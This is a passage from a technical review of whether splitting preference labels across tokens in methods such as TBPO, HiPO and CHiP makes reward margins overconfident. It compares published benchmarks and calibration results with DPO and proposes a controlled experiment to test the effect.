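A partial implicit reward also has a different meaning from a TCRM score. Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum up to token t equals

β log E[e^(r/β)],

where r is the final implicit reward and the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the response. This exponential average lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. Suppose two endings are equally likely and would give final rewards of 0 and 0.847. Their average is 0.42, but with β = 0.05, the value used in the comparison, the exponential average is 0.81. A halfway score can therefore be far from the expected final reward without any error in training.

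Nikulkov also measures the squared difference between intermediate and final scores, averaged over tokens. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the average is 0.34 for TCRM, 2.10 for the ordinary reward model and 4.78 for ImplicitPRM. Nikulkov treats TCRM's low values as the strongest evidence that its scores approximate the expected final reward. But halving every reward would divide this average by four without changing either accuracy, so the comparison also depends on how large each model's rewards are.

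#### Finding the mistake in a solution

A model that estimates the outcome well may still fail to find where a solution went wrong. On ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find the first error in mathematical solutions, an 8-billion-parameter TCRM model trained on final-answer labels scored 44.9 out of 100. ImplicitPRM scored 43.2, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with labels for individual steps scored 73.5.

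Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, distinguish a prefix's expected success, which depends on what comes after it, from the correctness of its latest step. A flawless start on a very hard problem may still have a low chance of success. They tried a loss with one likelihood term per solution, based on the highest error probability among its prefixes. The model soon made meaningful predictions only for the complete solution and gave every earlier prefix a trivial value, because the complete solution contains all the shorter prefixes and was enough to predict the label. Counting a label once avoids treating it as several observations, but the loss still needs a way to make the earlier scores useful. Jia and colleagues use a weighted average that always gives each prefix some influence.

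### Are the intermediate scores true expectations?

Nikulkov tested whether TCRM's intermediate scores equal the expected final score given the text so far. Early scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, and both gaps shrank as the responses went on. Perfect predictions would show the same pattern, because the responses were grouped by outcome. Similarly, a forecaster who correctly gives a 30% chance of rain every day will seem to have given too low a chance if you look only at the days when it rained.

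The squared error fell steadily towards the end of the response. It did not reach zero, because the token that marks the end often causes a large jump in the score.

The more telling check uses the remaining error, which is the final score minus the intermediate one. If the intermediate score were a true expectation of the final score, this error would be uncorrelated with it. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, with high intermediate scores tending to rise further and low ones to fall further. The intermediate scores were therefore too moderate compared with the final ones, and Nikulkov concludes that the expectation property holds only approximately.

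This test compares the model's outputs with each other, not with people's preferences. Doubling all the rewards would make every predicted preference more extreme without changing the correlation. Nikulkov reports only accuracies and score differences for these models, so the calibration of both their halfway and final preferences is unknown.

Even an exact expected reward would not give a calibrated preference for partial responses. Suppose that, halfway through two responses, the final margin is equally likely to be 0 or 4.394. The preferred response would win 50% of the time in the first case and 98.8% in the second, or 74% on average. But applying the logistic function to the expected margin, 2.197, gives 90%. Repeating the label is better for this prediction, because a Bradley-Terry term that used the copied label at the halfway point would fit a margin of 1.07 and predict the correct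 74%.

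## What has been measured in models trained on preferences

Published models trained with split losses mostly beat DPO on benchmarks, even though exact calculation suggests that these losses exaggerate preferences. The benchmarks score the text a model writes or the answers it picks without using the total reward margin, so they provide little evidence about calibration.

### TBPO's benchmark scores

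Nguyen and colleagues tested TBPO by training a fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback pairs and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on pairs from a related dataset. The labels came from GPT-4 ratings in the first dataset and from a reward model, ArmoRM, in the second, so no person judged the training pairs. They compared TBPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses (SFT), DPO, TDPO, TIS-DPO and BPO, which applies the same Bregman family of losses once to each pair of whole responses. The table gives the average score over six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and arithmetic.

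| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 |
| TBPO without state weights | Not reported | 68.37 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

The standard errors reported with the individual scores imply a standard error of about 0.65 points for the difference between two averages. TBPO-A's lead over DPO on Llama is more than six times that, and TBPO-Q's lead on Mistral is about two and a half times. These standard errors account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The gains also vary by test, with nearly half of the total gain over DPO on Mistral coming from the arithmetic test GSM8K. On Llama, the largest gain is 8 points on the science questions in ARC.

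BPO is the most informative baseline because it is the closest single-term counterpart of TBPO. Even without state weights, TBPO beats BPO by 2.65 points on Llama. But the methods differ in more than the number of terms, because TBPO also averages over steps and ignores tokens beyond the length of the shorter response. Nguyen and colleagues also had to write their own version of BPO because its developers had not released their code.

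These scores are evidence against the simple prediction that splitting the label produces huge margins, which then ruin the text. The margins may have stayed far below their limiting values, which is plausible after one pass at a low learning rate. Alternatively, they may have grown large, but the benchmarks were insensitive to the change.

### Win rates, length and entropy

Language models judged which of two responses was better. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, TBPO-Q had a win rate of 73% against DPO, 70% against TIS-DPO and 66% against TDPO with a Llama judge, and slightly higher rates with a Mistral judge. On 200 prompts from the Helpful-Harmless dataset, the judges compared each model's response with the one human annotators had preferred. TBPO-A won 96% of these comparisons with one judge and 98% with the other, while DPO won 88% and 86%.

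A win rate can reward overconfidence. Suppose every prompt has two possible responses and 70% of judges prefer the first. A model that always writes the first response will win 56% of comparisons against a model that writes it 70% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The first model wins more often even though its choices don't reflect how large the majority is.

TBPO's responses were also shorter than those of the other methods, and it still led when Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the win rates for length. They attribute the brevity to better early decisions. It could also arise because, when the preferred response is longer, DPO raises the probability of its extra tokens, whereas TBPO doesn't train on them. Training DPO on pairs of responses truncated to equal length would show how much of the brevity comes from splitting the label.

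The entropy results seem more relevant to overconfidence, though they concern the text the model writes rather than its implicit reward. Nguyen and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 100 prompts and found higher entropy and more varied vocabulary with TBPO than with the DPO-style methods. They describe TBPO's outputs as "less over-confident at the token level".

A model can write varied text and still greatly overestimate how many people would prefer one response to another. If training reduces the probability of a rejected token from 1% to 0.0001%, the entropy at that position changes by less than 0.06 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms). With β = 0.1, the same drop in probability adds 0.92 to the margin, which alone moves an even prediction to a 72% preference.

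### Training on wrong labels

Nguyen and colleagues tested TBPO with wrong labels, which might badly hurt an overconfident method, by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of the training pairs. The Llama averages fell by 2.9 points, to 67.5 for TBPO-Q and 67.6 for TBPO-A. Both remained above DPO's 66.2, but DPO and the other baselines were trained on the original labels. The test therefore shows that TBPO tolerates some noise, but it doesn't show whether TBPO tolerates noise better than a single-term loss does.

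*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* includes the missing kind of baseline, DPO trained on the original labels, but for a different model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. DPO trained with 10% of labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against that baseline, falling to 41.7% with 20% flipped and 34.5% with 30%. A reward model judged the comparisons, so these win rates cannot be converted into TBPO's benchmark points.

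The same experiment included label smoothing, which treats each label as having a small chance of being wrong. When that chance is set to 10%, the best margin is finite, at 2.197, even for a label that nothing contradicts. This should restrain overconfidence, but the smoothed models won less often than ordinary DPO at every flip rate, with win rates of 43.9%, 36.6% and 29.9%.

Randomly flipping labels also moves the correct prediction closer to 50%. If 70% of labels favour A and a random 10% of all labels are flipped, only 66% still favour A. The best single margin falls from 0.847 to 0.663, and the sum of ten separately fitted token margins falls from 8.47 to 6.63. Noise slightly reduces the excess margin that splitting can cause, so stable benchmark scores under noise are weak evidence about calibration.

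### What the HiPO and CHiP ablations isolate

HiPO splits each preference label over three segments and the whole answer. Kachroo and colleagues compared it with DPO on five mathematics benchmarks and trained models on one segment at a time. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from the untrained model. The last three rows follow one model through successive training stages.

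| Training | Logistic terms per label | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original answers | 1 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Restatement of the question only | 1 | +4.5 | −2.0 |
| Reasoning only | 1 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Final answer only | 1 | −6.3 | −2.1 |
| All four terms, stage 1 | 4 | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| All four terms, stage 2 | 4 | +3.7 | −0.9 |
| All four terms, stage 3 | 4 | +4.2 | −1.3 |

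On Qwen, a single-term loss on the restatement gave the best result, slightly better than the full four-term procedure. On Llama, the four-term loss helped in the first stage, but after two more stages the model scored below both its starting point and DPO. Training Llama on the reasoning alone produced a gain only because of AIME24, a competition with 30 problems. The average change over the other four benchmarks was −0.8 points.

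The comparison with DPO changes the data as well as the loss. The DPO model was trained on the original answers, and the HiPO model on GPT-4.1's rewrites of them. The rewriting prompt told GPT-4.1 which answer people had preferred and to keep that one better, so some of the preference signal may come from GPT-4.1. Kachroo and colleagues list an ablation that collapses the segments into a single preference score, which would be close to the right control, but their results tables don't include it.

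Fu and colleagues report larger and more consistent gains for CHiP, which they trained on about 5,000 pairs of image descriptions. On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA's responses with hallucinated objects fell from 14.1% before training to 11.0% with DPO and 4.9% with CHiP. For a second model, Muffin, the figures were 21.5%, 13.1% and 6.2%. However, on another benchmark, LLaVA's descriptions covered fewer of the objects in the pictures with CHiP (57.8%) than with DPO (61.0%).

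Removing parts of CHiP from the LLaVA version gave these hallucination rates:

- 8.6% without the segment term, which reuses the preference label,
- 6.1% without the token term, which is a difference of divergences,
- 9.8% without either, and
- 9.2% without the comparison between real and noisy images.

The segment term helps, but it also gives extra weight to the passages that changed when hallucinations were corrected. An experiment that used the same weights inside one logistic function would separate the effect of this weighting from the effect of reusing the label. On MMHal-Bench, a smaller question-answering test, human experts rated CHiP and DPO equal on 63.5% of samples and preferred CHiP on 24%, leaving 12.5% for DPO.

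### How well calibrated single-term models are

DPO may exaggerate preferences even without splitting the label, so only overconfidence beyond DPO's can be attributed to the split. Researchers have measured reward probabilities directly more often for explicit reward models than for DPO, and the results depend heavily on what counts as the correct answer.

*WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3% on the benchmark RM-Bench. Its model learns ordered quality levels instead of a Bradley-Terry reward. The evaluators first fitted a scale and an offset to the model's score differences on half of the test data, so the figure is the error that remains after recalibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors on RewardBench of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter baseline, 10.6% for its own reward model and 5.2% for a version with further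 training. These errors compare predictions with three quality tiers (bad, normal and good), not with how often people prefer one response to another.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* evaluated all the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench2 leaderboard, but its main plot shows only the ten best calibrated. This selection helps readers find a good model but makes the typical model look better calibrated than it is.

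These benchmarks also tend to use pairs or groups in which one answer is correct. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response in a pair, and the benchmark counts that response as correct in nearly every such case. A model that predicts 70% matches those people but looks underconfident on the benchmark. A model can also be well calibrated on the benchmark and still be overconfident about ordinary pairs on which people disagree. The same limitation applies to the calibration errors below 0.1 that *RewardUQ* found on RewardBench.

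*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) compared DPO with an explicit reward model trained on the same human judgments of Reddit summaries, in the same order. DPO had lower validation accuracy across three model sizes and four random seeds. According to the paper, DPO's loss covers all the tokens, whereas the explicit model is scored only at the last one. DPO still adds the token scores inside one logistic function, however. Its lower accuracy does not by itself show overconfidence, but a less accurate model needs lower average confidence to stay calibrated.

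DPO's overconfidence is also unlikely to be constant. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that margins grow as the model's probabilities sharpen during training. Its method flags labels that conflict with a trained model's margins, and it divides all margins by their typical spread so that this growth doesn't increase the number of labels it flags. Dividing by one common spread would not remove excess margin that grows with response length, so after split training the method could wrongly treat a minority opinion about two long responses as a labelling error.

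Xie and colleagues tested five released language models and found average calibration errors between 0.111 and 0.256. These errors compare the models' confidence with whether their answers were correct, not with which response people prefer.

### Annotator agreement as a yardstick

Even without a calibration study, the rate at which annotators agree limits how confident a reward model should be. The InstructGPT paper reports that its training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If a fraction q of people prefer A, two people chosen at random agree with probability

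q² + (1 − q)².

If every pair had the same q, 73% agreement would mean that 84% of people preferred the more popular response. The same agreement rate could also arise if people were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The best possible accuracy at predicting one person's choice would be 84% in the first case and 73% in the second. Other distributions of q with the same agreement rate give values between these two.

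A calibrated model's average confidence in its predicted winners equals its accuracy. For comparisons like InstructGPT's, that average therefore cannot exceed 84%. A model that averaged 95% would be overconfident regardless of the loss used to train it, and a developer could detect this without knowing the true preference on any pair.

Agreement rates between judges are comparable only when they come from similar pairs of responses. In TBPO's Helpful-Harmless test, the two judges agreed on 97% of the comparisons involving TBPO-A. Since one judge chose TBPO-A's response 96% of the time and the other 98%, they would have agreed on 94% even if their choices were unrelated. On MT-Bench, where the competing responses were closer in quality, the judges agreed on only 70.6% of 480 comparisons.

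The limit on confidence also shows why calibration error is a poor measure of the excess caused by splitting. Take pairs on which 84% of people agree, so that the correct margin is 1.66:

| Total margin | Predicted preference | Calibration gap in percentage points | Log loss on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66 | 84% | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3.32 | 96.5% | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| 16.6 | Almost 100% | 16.0 | 2.65 |

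If DPO's margin is twice the correct size and a split loss makes it ten times the correct size, the calibration gap grows by only 3.5 percentage points, but the log loss more than quadruples. In a study that reported only calibration error, this fivefold difference in preference strength could easily look minor.

### Distortion with one term per comparison

Bradley-Terry training can distort a model's probabilities even when no label is split, and the distortion doesn't always make them too extreme. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to predict which of 12 possible outcomes occurs when a simulated robot pushes a cube. They obtained the exact probability of each outcome by running all 80 combinations of the hidden conditions.

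Training then continued on comparisons. A truthful judge saw the actual outcome and chose the closer of two candidate outcomes. The loss had one term per comparison, based on the model's probabilities for the two candidates. It equals the DPO loss with β = 1 and a reference model that gives all outcomes the same probability.

Before this training, the model assigned 0.8% of its probability to outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. Afterwards it assigned them 39% in one run and 43% in another. The average entropy of its predictions rose from 0.54 nats, close to the true value of 0.53, to about 1.4. The predictions had become too flat, whereas splitting a label should make them overconfident.

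Truthful comparisons can have this effect. Suppose a cube stops on the left 60% of the time, on the right 40% of the time and never in the middle. Each comparison favors the position closer to where the cube stopped, so the middle beats the left whenever the cube stops on the right. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons for each of the three pairs gives the left a probability of 43%, the middle 33% and the right 25%, because the comparisons measure closeness but the loss uses them as evidence of frequency.

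More training data did not reduce the probability that the models gave to outcomes that never occurred. Shi and colleagues calculated before training that the loss's best-fitting probabilities would put 37.9% on these outcomes. The trained models put 33% on them with 16 comparisons per condition and between 38% and 43% with 64 or more. Training on the same comparisons with a different likelihood, which used the judge's actual rule, kept this error below 1.5%.

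Because of the distortion, the model wrongly rejected the push in about 13% of all the conditions it had trained on, up from 1.7%, under a safety threshold chosen before the extra training. Choosing a new threshold removed most of the loss but required knowing the true probabilities.

This experiment used a setting similar to DPO but had no reference language model or long text, so it doesn't measure ordinary DPO. It does show that badly distorted probabilities in a split-trained model aren't enough to conclude that splitting caused the distortion. Testing that also requires training the same starting model on the same data with a single-term loss.

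### A direct test of splitting

The experiments with TBPO, HiPO and CHiP all change something besides the number of logistic terms, and their main outcomes are text quality and accuracy. A direct test would change one feature at a time and compare the total margin with known preferences. Six losses would be enough:

| Loss | What it adds to the previous one |
|---|---|
| DPO | Starting point |
| DPO on the first T tokens of both responses | Drops tokens beyond the shorter response |
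| Summed split loss on those tokens | Gives each step its own logistic function |
| Averaged split loss | Divides the loss by T |
| Averaged split loss with TBPO-A's state weights | Adjusts for different prefixes |
| TBPO-A with its published settings | Replaces the logistic step loss |

Comparing the second and third losses isolates the effect of splitting. Every run should use the same starting model, pairs and data order, with five random seeds for each loss. Nguyen and colleagues needed 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO and 2 hours 38 minutes for TBPO-A on four H100 processors. Thirty runs of that size would take less than four days.

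The training labels used for TBPO would not be suitable. ArmoRM always labels a given pair the same way, so a model that predicts its labels with near certainty may be right about those labels but wrong about people's preferences. An easy first stage could treat the reward difference r_A − r_B from an existing reward model as the truth and draw each label at random, favouring A with probability σ(r_A − r_B). The correct margin for every pair would then be known exactly, and the researchers could calculate the expected endpoint of each loss before training, as Shi and colleagues did.

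In a second stage, researchers could train a model on human labels and then ask ten people to judge each of 1,000 new pairs, divided into five groups by length. If the true win rates within a group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the group's average win rate would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. One label per pair on a larger set of pairs would also reveal average miscalibration, but repeated labels show which pairs people disagree about.

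Length has to vary independently of quality. One way is to end both responses with the same paragraph of 0, 50 or 200 tokens, with the length chosen at random. This padding gives judges little reason to change their preferences, but it adds up to 200 terms to a split loss. Some judges may dislike the padding, so the judges should see the padded versions too.

The analysis would proceed in four steps:

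1. Compute the total margin for every new pair, not just the probabilities at individual steps. For TBPO-A, do this both with and without the divergences that its advantages include.
2. Measure how much the total margin grows with length among pairs with the same win rate.
3. Within each length group, fit the temperature that best matches the margins to the new labels, and report the log loss and calibration error before that correction.
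4. Divide each loss's temperature by that of DPO on the same tokens. This ratio is the excess over single-term training, and it keeps growing after the calibration error has levelled off.

Averaging slows training, so a comparison after one pass could miss an excess that appears later. The researchers should save each model at several points and compare losses both at the same number of updates and at the same accuracy on new pairs. They should also continue some runs well beyond the usual single pass.

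If the ratio rose with length for the summed split loss but not for DPO, that would confirm the calculated effect in a language model. If it stayed near 1 after one pass and rose only in the longer runs, early stopping would explain why TBPO's benchmark scores look good. If the state weights brought it back to 1, they would be correcting the preference strength as well as improving the scores. A ratio near 1 at every length, even after long training, would mean that shared parameters prevent the token margins from adding up as they do when each can vary separately.
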